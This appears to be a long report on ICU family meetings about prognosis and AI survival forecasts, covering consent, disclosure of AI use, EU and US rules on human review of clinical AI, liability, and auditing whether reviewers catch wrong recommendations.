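The man's doctor has set the preference prediction aside, but she still has to meet with his son and daughter and tell them what she expects. In several trials, better family meetings improved communication but rarely made relatives less distressed. None of these trials tested a modern AI system. The closest one gave families a survival estimate from a statistical model, much as the doctor might show them the 35% on her screen.

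### The meeting in order

American guidelines cited by Sviri and colleagues recommend that the intensive care team meet the family within 24 to 48 hours of admission and regularly after that. The man has been in intensive care for three weeks, so this shouldn't be the team's first meeting with his family.

The doctor, the bedside nurse, the second doctor and anyone else who talks to the patient's children first agree among themselves on the diagnosis, his chances and which treatments they are really prepared to offer. If a nurse tells the daughter that he had a good night and a surgeon tells the son that his lungs are finished, the children will arrive with different prognoses, both from staff. If the staff can't agree, the doctor should tell the family so.

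Once the children are in the room, she asks what they have understood so far. Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, show why she needs to ask both what they think the doctor expects and what they expect themselves. For example, a doctor might give a patient a 20% chance of living another year, while the patient's wife thinks the doctor's estimate is 50% and her own is 90%. Misunderstanding accounts for 30 points of the 70-point gap between her estimate and the doctor's, and disagreement accounts for the other 40.

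The researchers studied recordings of 137 meetings about patients who had been on a ventilator for at least ten days, and questioned the doctor and a relative before and after each meeting. Afterwards, the doctors' median estimate of one-year survival was 60%. The relatives' median guess at the doctors' estimate was 70%, and the relatives' own median estimate was 89.5%. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide, but the gap between doctors and relatives seems to have come more from relatives disagreeing with the doctors than from misunderstanding them.

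The meetings reduced the median misunderstanding from 22 points to 15, but 42% of relatives were still wrong about the doctor's estimate by at least 20 points. Doctors were wrong about the relatives' estimates by that much in 40% of cases.

Relatives may disagree with a prognosis because they want to keep hoping, because of their faith, or because they know the patient in a way the doctor doesn't. Repeating the prognosis won't change these reasons. So the doctor asks, "What do you think I expect to happen?" and then, "What do you expect?" If a patient's son gives a far too optimistic answer to the first question, she needs to explain the prognosis again. If he understands her but says his father has always beaten the odds, she should ask about those earlier illnesses, because she may learn something about the father's health or values.

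She then gives the prognosis as a number out of 100, describes the life that might follow, and uses the word "die". Vick and colleagues checked each recording for 13 good habits, such as discussing prognosis and checking what the family had understood, and found a median of six. Across all the meetings, relatives' misunderstanding wasn't significantly lower when doctors did more of these things. Among the 78 relatives whose misunderstanding was at least 20 points at the start, each extra habit was associated with 1.7 points less misunderstanding. This result is exploratory and the effect is modest, since six more habits would correspond to a reduction of only about ten points.

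A personalised figure doesn't seem to persuade families either. *Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (Cox et al., 2019) tested an online tool with relatives of 277 patients on prolonged ventilation. Before a family meeting, the tool showed a survival estimate for the patient, explained the options and asked about the patient's values. Relatives who used it then put the chance of surviving a year at a median of 86%, compared with 92.5% among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The statistical model's median was 56% and the doctors' was 50%. Some clinicians may have used ideas from the tool with the comparison group, which could have hidden an effect. Still, the man's doctor shouldn't expect her 35% estimate to convince his son just because a computer calculated it.

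She then asks the children what the man valued, keeping their answers separate from what they want themselves. In research cited by Sviri and colleagues, the recorded goals of intensive care patients with life-limiting illness most often concerned relationships, place, independence and physical comfort, and least often a longer life. Relatives can lose sight of such goals. In Cox and colleagues' trial, 43% of those who used the tool favoured more aggressive treatment than they said the patient would want. Some may have feared an irreversible mistake, which is a respectable reason. The doctor can ask gently, "You told me he'd hate this. What makes you want to carry on?"

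The doctor makes a recommendation only after hearing from the patient's children. Sviri and colleagues consider this part of sharing a decision, and warn doctors against overloading families with choices. Listing ventilation, dialysis and resuscitation as options without a recommendation leaves the children to do the doctor's job. The guidelines described in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (2025) also call for offering comfort-focused care as an alternative when the prognosis is poor. Her recommendation should depend on what the children told her. She might recommend continuing treatment for a fixed period, say that comfort care is the other reasonable choice, and give a reason that refers to their answers.

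Then she stops talking so that the family can speak. *A communication strategy and brochure for relatives of patients dying in the ICU* (Lautrette and colleagues, 2007) reports a French trial in which the new style of meeting lasted a median of 30 minutes instead of 20, and relatives spoke for 14 minutes instead of 5. Nearly all the extra time therefore went to the family. The man's condition is stable, so his children can also go home and think before they answer.

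### Whether better meetings help relatives

Lautrette and colleagues' trial is the main reason to hope that a better meeting spares families some suffering. It combined the longer conference with a brochure on bereavement. A later American trial, PARTNER, trained nurses to support families throughout the patient's stay. According to *Impact of a family support intervention on hospitalization costs and hospital readmissions*, five intensive care units adopted the programme in stages, which allowed a comparison with usual care. *Nurse-Led Family Support Intervention for Families of Critically Ill Patients* (Naef, Jeitziner and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea in Switzerland.

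| Trial | Size | What improved | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lautrette | Relatives of 126 dying patients | After 90 days, symptoms of post-traumatic stress (45% against 69%), anxiety (45% against 67%) and depression (29% against 56%) | – |
| PARTNER | 1,420 patients | Communication (69.1 against 62.7 out of 100) | Anxiety and depression after six months (11.7 against 12.0 out of 42) |
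| Cox | 277 patients | Slightly less conflict about the decision | Agreement on prognosis; relatives' distress |
| Naef | 885 relatives | Communication (3.82 against 3.45 out of 5); support from nurses | Overall satisfaction (81.8 against 79.4 out of 100) |

The French trial's result stands out but may not apply to the man's children, because doctors expected the trial's patients to die within days. The meetings therefore prepared families for a death more than they helped them choose between treatments. Only 108 relatives answered the questions at 90 days.

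Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, combined 15 trials, including the French one, with 3,678 patients in total. They found no significant effect on relatives' depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. *Non-pharmacological interventions for the treatment of post-intensive care family syndrome in caregivers* pooled six studies and reached a similar result for anxiety and depression.

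Wang and colleagues also found no improvement in communication, but their analysis doesn't include PARTNER and predates the Swiss trial. In both trials, specially trained nurses kept returning to the family, which may work better than a leaflet or a single meeting but takes more staff time. The Swiss nurses spent a median of 250 minutes with each family, and only 23% of families received every part of the programme on schedule.

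Relatives' distress may be the wrong test of these conversations. A daughter who fully understands that her father will probably die has good reason to be upset, and she needs that understanding to take part in the decision. Marshall and colleagues suggest structured tools for these conversations and rate the evidence as moderately certain. *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* describes a 370-patient trial of a digital tool for families combined with scheduled meetings. The main outcome is how patient-centred the care is, and relatives' distress is a secondary outcome.

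### When patients hear the odds of resuscitation

Patients who can speak for themselves may choose differently once they know the likely outcomes. Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, randomly assigned 206 junior doctors in six Swiss teaching hospitals to a workshop on either general communication skills or shared decision-making. The shared decision-making workshop used a checklist, pictures of resuscitation and ventilation, and a graph of what usually happens after a cardiac arrest in hospital. Fewer than 20% of patients who have such an arrest survive to leave hospital, and about 40% of the survivors have substantial neurological problems.

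The doctors then discussed code status with 2,663 patients. In the shared decision-making group, 50.0% chose not to have resuscitation, compared with 37.2% in the other group. Most of this gap remained 30 days after discharge, when the figures were 48.0% and 36.7%.

These patients knew more about resuscitation than the other group (4.0 against 3.2 out of 6) and felt less uncertain (14.4 against 21.8 on a 100-point scale of decisional conflict). This is better evidence that they made informed choices than their higher number of refusals, which is neither good nor bad in itself. They also felt slightly more pressure, though both groups felt very little (0.7 against 0.4 out of 10). The researchers didn't measure regret, and too few patients had a cardiac arrest to show how the choices turned out.

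If the graph had shown survival as far lower than it is, more patients might have refused resuscitation and felt just as certain of a decision based on wrong information. The Swiss doctors showed typical results, whereas an AI tool could show each patient a personal estimate. That would be more relevant if it were accurate, but a good conversation would also make a wrong estimate more persuasive. The doctor therefore has to check the estimate before the meeting, because the patient or family will rarely be able to.

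The Swiss team also used a prediction to decide whom to include. They left out patients whose predicted chance of surviving an arrest in good neurological condition was below 1.7%, because the team saw no real choice to discuss, though a patient might disagree. If a hospital used an AI score in the same way, it would exclude some patients from the conversation because of an estimate they never saw.

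The information also affected choices about ventilation. Patients in the shared decision-making group were less likely to want a ventilator if they deteriorated without a cardiac arrest (65.7% against 72.0%). Doctors should therefore ask about resuscitation and ventilation separately and record both answers.

### Consent to treatment, to AI and to the use of data

A daughter's consent to stop her father's ventilator does not permit the hospital to give his scans to a software company. Hospitals can easily confuse these two permissions, particularly if one form covers both.

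| What the permission covers | What the doctor might ask | What a refusal should mean |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment or its withdrawal | "Do you agree that we should stop the ventilator?" | The law decides what happens next |
| AI in the recommendation | "Do you mind if I take this program's estimate into account?" | The doctor relies on her own forecast and her colleague's |
| The patient's data | "May we use his records to improve the program?" | His care continues unchanged |

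Whose agreement a doctor needs to withdraw life support depends on where the doctor works. Whoever agrees should know what will happen afterwards. Marshall and colleagues suggest that staff follow a set procedure for assessing and treating symptoms before removing the breathing tube, while reducing support, and afterwards. The doctor can explain how staff will treat breathlessness, who may be in the room, and that the patient may not die at once.

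Consent to the use of AI is less clear-cut, because doctors don't normally ask permission to calculate a severity score or phone a colleague. Telling a family about a tool also differs from asking their permission to use it. The PARTNER hospitals treated their programme as an improvement in care, so they told relatives about it and asked for consent only to the long-term follow-up. A hospital could treat an AI forecast in the same way, unless local law requires more. Searching the man's private messages goes well beyond making a forecast and needs its own permission.

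If the son objects after his father's doctor has seen the forecast, she can't forget it, but she can go back to the estimate she wrote down beforehand and share it with him.

The doctor should ask separately for permission to use the man's records to train the next version of the model, because this is different from running the model on them to guide his care. Naef and colleagues, for example, used patients' clinical data only with consent from the patient, or from a relative if the patient lacked capacity. The doctor should keep this question out of the meeting about the ventilator. Otherwise, a frightened son might think that saying yes will get his father better treatment.

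### When to mention the AI

Hospitals haven't settled whether to tell patients about AI at all. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a health information chief at Mass General Brigham, the chief executive of K Health and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, an American government research agency, were still debating the question.

Telling families whenever AI is used is the simplest rule. Nobody has to judge how much the AI mattered, and no relative finds out months later from the medical record. A family that knows about the model can also correct what staff entered into it. But much of intensive care uses software, and a family that hears about the AI in every alarm and typed note will learn little from it. Some relatives might conclude that a machine had decided the patient should die. Each mention also takes attention from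 the prognosis, which many relatives already misunderstand.

The doctor could instead mention AI only when it affects the decision. This limits the conversation to things the family might want to challenge, but it relies on her knowing what influenced her. If she had estimated 30% and the AI then gave 35%, she might believe the AI made no difference, even though it could have made her more confident. Doctors in the experiments on wrong advice often followed it without noticing the error.

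Waiting for the family to ask about AI respects people who don't want technical details, and treats AI like any other hospital equipment. But relatives can't ask about a program they have never heard of. When the decision is irreversible, waiting is also a poor way to choose who gets the information, because those who ask will probably be the most confident or the most suspicious.

A better rule is to tell the family whenever someone on the team has looked at an AI forecast or recommendation about the patient before deciding what to recommend. The rule applies whether or not the doctor agreed with the output, so she doesn't have to judge how much it influenced her. A general notice can cover software that only writes notes or sorts alarms. If the doctor and the model disagree, the family should hear both estimates, especially when the model's is more hopeful.

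Surveys offer limited help. In the survey of 1,169 people described earlier, about 15% would not want a preference predictor used for them after an accident, so a hospital that never mentioned such a tool would eventually use it on someone who objected. But respondents were asked to imagine an accident, not to consider hearing an AI prognosis for somebody they love. There seems to be little survey evidence from relatives who have attended one of these meetings. A hospital could start by reading them two versions of the same explanation, with and without mention of the AI, and asking what they understood from each.

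### A specimen explanation and the note to match

The man's doctor might tell his children:

> "Your father is very ill, and he may die even if we carry on with everything. If I had 100 patients like him, I'd expect about 35 to be alive in six months and about 65 to have died. I can't tell you which group he'll be in. If he lives, he'll probably be here for another couple of months. After that I'd expect him to get a bit breathless and need some help each day. The 35 comes from a computer program that compares him with past patients. I wrote down my own estimate before I looked, and it was between 20 and 40. The program's number may be too low, because some of those past patients died after their doctors stopped treatment. The program has no information about what matters to him, and nothing has been decided because of it. If you'd rather I left it out, I'll go by my own estimate and my colleague's.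 That was a lot to take in. What will you tell the rest of the family tonight?"

Nobody has tested this wording. It gives the prognosis before mentioning the program, and it gives both the number who survive and the number who die, because either number alone can slant the message. The last question lets her check what the children understood without making them feel quizzed.

The clinician writes the note straight after the conversation, because what was said in even a good conversation can be lost by the next shift. Sviri and colleagues cite a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time.

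| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Meeting | Day 22, 45 minutes. Son, daughter, bedside nurse and me. |
| Prognosis given | About 35 in 100 alive at six months, probably with some daily help and slight breathlessness. |
| AI output | Survival model (name and version), opened at 11:20, 35%. I checked the entries against his chart. |
| Forecasts made without it | Mine 20–40%. Second doctor's 25–45%. |
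| What I told the family about AI | That we used it, and that it may be too pessimistic. Neither child objected. |
| What they understood | Son: "One in three, and he'd need help." Daughter: "He'll probably die, but you're not sure." |
| His values | Daughter: he said he would hate to depend on anyone. Son: he would accept help at home. Unresolved. |
| Recommendation | Two more weeks of treatment, because the outlook is uncertain and we don't yet know what he would accept. |
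| Agreement | Both agree to the two weeks. Neither has agreed to withdrawal. |
| Data | I made no request to use his records for research or training. |
| Next meetings | Day 29 for progress, day 36 for a decision. |

### Setting up a time-limited trial

The two weeks in the note are a time-limited trial. *Admission to intensive care*, a review of decisions about very old patients, gives two reasons for such a trial: forecasts become more stable as doctors see how the patient responds, and the family gets time to understand the situation and trust the staff.

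Nobody knows the best length. Sviri and colleagues cite a study of patients aged 80 or over in which the outlook was especially uncertain during the first seven days after admission, and the length of that period depended on frailty, severity of illness and organ support. The study doesn't give a figure for a 70-year-old on day 22. His doctor first considered one week, but she expects any recovery to take a couple of months, so a week may be too short to see any change.

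Suppose there were 200 patients like him, and 70 would survive if treatment continued. Of those 70, 42 would show clear improvement within one week and 63 within two. If doctors stopped treating every patient who hadn't clearly improved by the end of the trial, 28 of the 70 would die with a one-week trial and 7 with a two-week trial.

The longer trial saves 21 lives, but the 130 patients who will die anyway could each spend up to seven more days on life support. That is as many as 910 days, or about 43 for every life saved. Most people would probably accept this if those days are reasonably comfortable, but it is much harder to justify if they are miserable, because the patients who suffer aren't the ones who benefit. The man's doctor should therefore make his comfort a condition of the trial.

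She and the children also need to agree on what would count as success or failure. These signs are only illustrative:

- **Success:** he needs clearly less oxygen than today, and can breathe for two hours with little help from the ventilator.
- **Failure:** his oxygen needs rise for three days despite treatment, another organ fails, or staff can't relieve his distress.
- **Neither:** the family and the team meet on day 36 anyway and choose again, with a new reason if they extend the trial.

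The last case needs a plan because otherwise two weeks can turn into two months without anyone deciding that they should. If his AI score dropped only because his kidneys failed, the lower score shouldn't count as a separate sign of failure.

They should also decide now what staff will do if he gets worse before day 36, including whether to attempt resuscitation if his heart stops and whether to start dialysis.

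The review describes doctors as withdrawing treatment at the end of the agreed period if it is failing. It is safer to make a new decision then, since 7 of the 70 potential survivors in the example hadn't improved by that date. But the doctor should tell the children at the start that she expects to recommend stopping if the patient is worse. Otherwise they may think they agreed to two weeks of treatment, while she thinks they agreed to a withdrawal.

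According to Sviri and colleagues, time-limited trials may improve family meetings and reduce the amount and duration of intensive treatment. Reducing treatment is a benefit only if it is stopped for the right patients, which those measures can't show. A time-limited trial also keeps a decision revisable only while treatment preserves the patient's options, which is possible for a patient on a ventilator but not for one whose gangrene is spreading up the leg.

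### Planned surgery with the patient in the room

In an invented case, a 62-year-old woman has diabetes and an infected foot, and her surgeon recommends amputating the leg below the knee. An AI model estimates a 25% chance that the foot would heal within three months without an amputation. She has capacity, so the decision is hers, and her family joins the conversation only if she wants them there.

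Unlike the man on the ventilator, she can speak for herself. If staff have entered that she can't walk because the clinic has only seen her in a wheelchair, she can tell them that she walked two miles a day before the infection began. She can also object to the use of AI, or say whether a one-in-four chance is worth three months of dressings and antibiotics.

To make that choice, she needs to know not only that the chance of healing is 25% but also how likely the infection is to spread while she waits, and whether she might then lose the leg above the knee or die. If the model predicts only healing, the surgeon has to tell her the other risks and how sure he is of them. He should describe both options as numbers out of 100 over the same period, so that the option with the model's figure doesn't seem more scientific.

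The Swiss code status trial is the closest evidence for this case because its patients also decided for themselves. Clear information changed many of their choices, but they could change their minds later, and this patient can't reverse an amputation. Unless the infection is too dangerous to delay surgery, the surgeon should hold two conversations with her at least a day apart and wait until the second to ask her to sign the consent form. Between the two, she could talk to someone who lives with an amputation. On the day of surgery, the surgeon should ask her again, and she can still refuse until the anaesthetic takes effect.

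Before then he also asks what he may do if he finds infection above the knee, because she will be unconscious when he has to decide. He records her code status, the name of the person she wants to speak for her, and what she would accept if a complication left her on a ventilator.

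## Meeting the legal duties on human review

The man's doctor wrote down her own forecast before opening the AI output, got an independent second opinion and told his children about the program. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but it doesn't yet require any of these steps, and some of them will never be compulsory for a tool like hers. Until the Act's main duties take effect, hospitals in the EU mostly have to follow older laws on medical devices, personal data and negligence.

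### Which clinical tools count as high-risk

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can qualify. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including the one on medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.

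Whether medical AI software counts as high-risk under EU law depends on its device class. MDCG (2025), the group of national representatives that coordinates EU device law, explains in a non-binding joint FAQ with the EU's AI Board that AI in classes IIa, IIb and III is high-risk. The device regulation itself puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or above, and in class III if those decisions could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. A company that sells a survival model for decisions about ventilators should therefore expect class III, the strictest.

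Other tools described so far could escape:

- **A model the hospital built for its own patients.** MDCG doesn't count in-house devices as high-risk. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes an exception if an outside body has assessed the device. A hospital that trains a model on local patients may therefore get better forecasts but fall outside the Act's oversight rules.
- **A patient preference predictor.** Device law covers software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. A developer could argue that its program predicts a person's choices and not his illness. If a court accepted that, the tool might not be high-risk at all, even though its output could help decide whether he lives.
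- **A general chatbot.** Its maker may never have intended it for medical use. A hospital that gives it a medical purpose could take on the maker's duties itself, but that is less clear when one doctor pastes in a patient's notes on her own initiative.

### What the maker must build

Article 14 is mainly a design duty for the company that supplies the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker must enable reviewers to:

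- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For an irreversible decision, the power to reverse an AI output is useful only until somebody acts on it. A stop button can halt the program, but it can't undo harm already done to the patient. Using it during surgery could even be dangerous, and MDCG warns that software for a highly autonomous surgical device shouldn't let a person intervene at a critical moment if this would leave the patient at risk.

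The AI Act's duty on automation bias is limited. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have to enable awareness of the bias, and that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness may not be enough, since the planted errors still misled trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

A maker could do more through the software's design. MDCG regards human oversight as a possible way to control risk, and device law ranks such controls, with safe design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and safety information last. Hiding the software's 35% forecast until the doctor has saved her own is a design measure, so it ranks above a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, which is only information. The FAQ doesn't discuss this example, but its ranking supports building the delay into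 the software.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a remote biometric system identifies someone, for instance by their face, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act has no such requirement for a recommendation to turn off a ventilator, so one reviewer can satisfy it. It is hard to see why a decision that would end a man's life should need fewer reviewers than a possible face match, though other laws or hospital policy may require a second doctor.

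### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as the "deployer", to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, but a hospital should treat it as part of the necessary support, because a senior doctor with three minutes per case can't re-examine the patient.

The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions. If a company sells a model only to prompt palliative care consultations, a doctor who uses its score as a reason to withdraw treatment is not following those instructions. If the hospital controls the system's input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Entering the man's current frailty instead of his frailty before the pneumonia would breach this duty.

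Hospitals must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. The model used in the man's case predicts whether he will be alive in six months, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete its record of the prediction just as it learned whether the prediction was right. Six months is too short for head injuries, where recovery can take two years.

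If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the maker and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also immediately report any serious incident it identifies. These duties work well when a program crashes or mixes up two patients, but badly when it falsely predicts death. The hospital with the 1,000 invented patients would have had nothing to report, because its eight wrongful deaths looked like correct predictions.

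Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. This duty does not cover a survival model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Telling the family whenever someone has looked at a forecast therefore goes further than the Act requires.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on July 27, 2026.

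| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Since February 2, 2025; the Omnibus made the duty lighter |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by August 2, 2030 |

The literacy duty is the only one in the table that already applies to hospitals. It requires a hospital to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

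Other older systems stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers the type and model, not just the individual copy. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a survival model in July 2028, it can still sell the same model in 2031 without meeting the new requirements. Makers have a reason to leave a weak design alone, because a significant improvement, perhaps a better way for doctors to check the output, would end the exemption. The 2030 deadline may give a public hospital better protection if its country's law counts it as a public authority.

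Article 14 might also be narrowed before it applies to medical devices. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must adopt rules specifying where device law already gives equal or better protection. In those areas, the Commission can limit the maker's duties, including those on human oversight, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The duties it can limit don't include the hospital's duties under Article 26. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, describes a separate proposal from December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

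### Explanations, and the effect of a doctor's signature

The man's son might ask the hospital what part the AI played. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them, and of the AI's role in it. Like the duty to inform, this right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this last condition as a reference to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

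Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Withdrawing life support has such effects. But if the doctor examined the patient, weighed the evidence and could have decided otherwise, the decision isn't solely automated, and Article 22 doesn't apply.

A doctor's signature alone wouldn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, which a doctor who signs 40 recommendations in an hour hasn't done.

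In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, if doctors at a hospital nearly always stopped treatment when a survival score fell below 5%, a court might treat the score as the decision, whoever signed the form. The hospital would then need a legal exception. For health data, that usually means either the patient's explicit consent, which an unconscious patient can't give, or a law serving a substantial public interest.

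Oddly, a patient may have a right to an explanation under the GDPR only if the doctor's review was careless, because a careful review takes the decision outside Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't provide that right for medical devices. After a careful review, the family would have to rely on ordinary medical law, under which doctors discuss the reasons for a treatment decision but may not have to explain how a model reached its figure.

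These rules may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the changes to the GDPR proposed in the wider reform package.

### American rules

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14. Its rules come from several federal and state laws, and they change often enough that a hospital should check the current wording before relying on them.

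The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an EEG. It must work from medical information and support a health professional's decision about a patient. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, with the intention that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. A program that lists the guideline and laboratory results behind its advice has a better claim to the exemption than one that shows only the recommendation "withdraw".

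The FDA, which revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, has regarded urgent decisions as a poor fit because a clinician may have no time to check the software's reasoning. That makes sense for advice during a cardiac arrest. But the man's doctor has days to decide about the ventilator, so time pressure wouldn't bring her software under FDA control, even though the decision is irreversible. The exemption also requires that she be able to review the basis of the advice, but the maker doesn't have to show that doctors do so or that they notice mistakes.

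A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule doesn't ban these inputs. An American hospital that adopted a model like the Amsterdam one would have to examine it closely, because age influenced the doctors' choices more than anything else on the form.

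Texas requires health care providers to tell patients or their representatives about the use of AI in the patients' care. In California, clinics and hospitals must label messages that generative AI writes to patients about their clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Human review can therefore replace disclosure in California, and the law doesn't specify how careful that review must be.

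Both states also limit insurers' use of AI. In California, only a physician or another competent licensed professional may refuse coverage on the grounds that care isn't medically necessary. Texas bars the companies that review claims from using automated systems to make such refusals. These laws don't cover the doctor's own recommendation, but they matter at the end of life because an insurer that stops paying for intensive care can put pressure on a family that hasn't yet made its decision.

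Professional guidance, such as the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health and the World Medical Association's 2025 statement on AI, has no legal force of its own, but a court could consult it when deciding what a careful doctor would have done. The WHO guidance starts from the principle that people should stay in control of medical decisions.

### Who is liable when the advice or the doctor is wrong

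Pham (2025) writes in *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI* that it can be hard to tell whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is liable for an AI error. None of the end-of-life rulings described earlier, from *Cruzan* to *Townsend*, depended on an AI output. The analysis below therefore applies general principles of negligence to the man's case.

If the AI wrongly recommends withdrawal and the doctor follows it, the court would ask whether a reasonably competent doctor could have made the same decision with the same information. Citing the AI's recommendation is unlikely to be a sufficient defence if it was based on kidney failure and the patient's chart showed that his kidneys hadn't failed. The doctor would have a much better defence if nothing at the bedside contradicted the forecast and two doctors had checked it. The hospital might be liable for buying a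 model that nobody had tested on similar patients, and the maker might be liable for a defective product. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product for this purpose, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law.

The family may also have to prove that the mistake made a difference. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. Britain's House of Lords refused him damages for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived anyway. A family whose father had a 35% chance could face the same argument over the years he lost. A court might treat the two cases differently, because turning off a ventilator hastens death far more directly than a late diagnosis does. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

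If the man's true chance was 60% and the AI model gave 35%, the error made withdrawal more likely and, under this rule, would also weaken his family's claim. Their lawyers would have to show that the model was too pessimistic, using records in which doctors had withdrawn treatment from other patients with low scores.

Suppose the AI correctly gives the patient a 35% chance of recovery, but the doctor believes it is 5% and withdraws treatment. The legal test is the same. Rejecting a tool that few hospitals use would rarely be negligent in itself. If the tool had become part of normal practice, she would need a good clinical reason for rejecting it, and the log would record that she had seen the more hopeful figure. If she instead continued treatment after a correct warning that he couldn't recover, he might suffer for weeks, but a claim would be less likely because the decision would not have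 caused his death.

A doctor who worries about being sued may conclude that agreeing with the program is safer, because she could cite its recommendation in her defense, while a record that she rejected it could be used against her. That would add a legal motive to automation bias. Requiring written reasons for both accepting and rejecting a recommendation, as in the review procedure above, would reduce this difference in legal risk.

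### Having a reviewer and catching errors

A hospital can easily document that it has a reviewer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams that have to show their company meets the Article 26 duty often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A better file would include the reviewer's training record, her written authority to reject an output and the logs, though even these wouldn't show whether she notices when the AI is wrong.

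In the following invented example, two hospitals have equally good paperwork, and each reviews 200 AI recommendations, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 4 of 190 | 11 of 190 |
| Total rejected | 12 (6%) | 12 (6%) |

Reviewers at Hospital A caught 80% of the errors, while those at Hospital B caught 10% and rejected nearly three times as much good advice. An inspector who only counted rejections would miss this difference, because both hospitals rejected the same number of recommendations.

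Article 14 gives a regulator some basis for asking for more, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". MDCG also reads the Act as requiring makers to validate human oversight along with accuracy and robustness. But neither text specifies how many errors reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to Article 14.

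A checklist takes little effort, and it would at least expose a hospital that has no reviewer or gives the job to someone too junior to object. It isn't enough for an irreversible decision, because Hospital B would pass. An inspector must know which ten recommendations were wrong to tell the two hospitals apart. But when doctors followed a wrong recommendation to withdraw treatment, the patient's death has usually removed the evidence that it was wrong.

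## Checking whether the review works in practice

Hospitals have almost no examples to follow when testing whether their reviewers catch bad AI advice. No published trial seems to have studied an AI system that recommends withdrawing life support. The trials in real clinics and wards tested tools that prompt a conversation or a palliative care referral. They measured how often clinicians acted on the prompt, which is weak evidence of whether anyone would notice a mistake.

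### How the prompting tools performed

The best-known example comes from cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, the model ranked the patients with appointments in the following week. Each clinician could open a list of up to six patients with the highest risk, if that risk was at least 10%. Unless they had opted out, clinicians received a text message on the morning of the appointment suggesting a "serious illness conversation" about the patient's goals and wishes. They also received a weekly email showing how many of these conversations they had held and how they compared with their peers.

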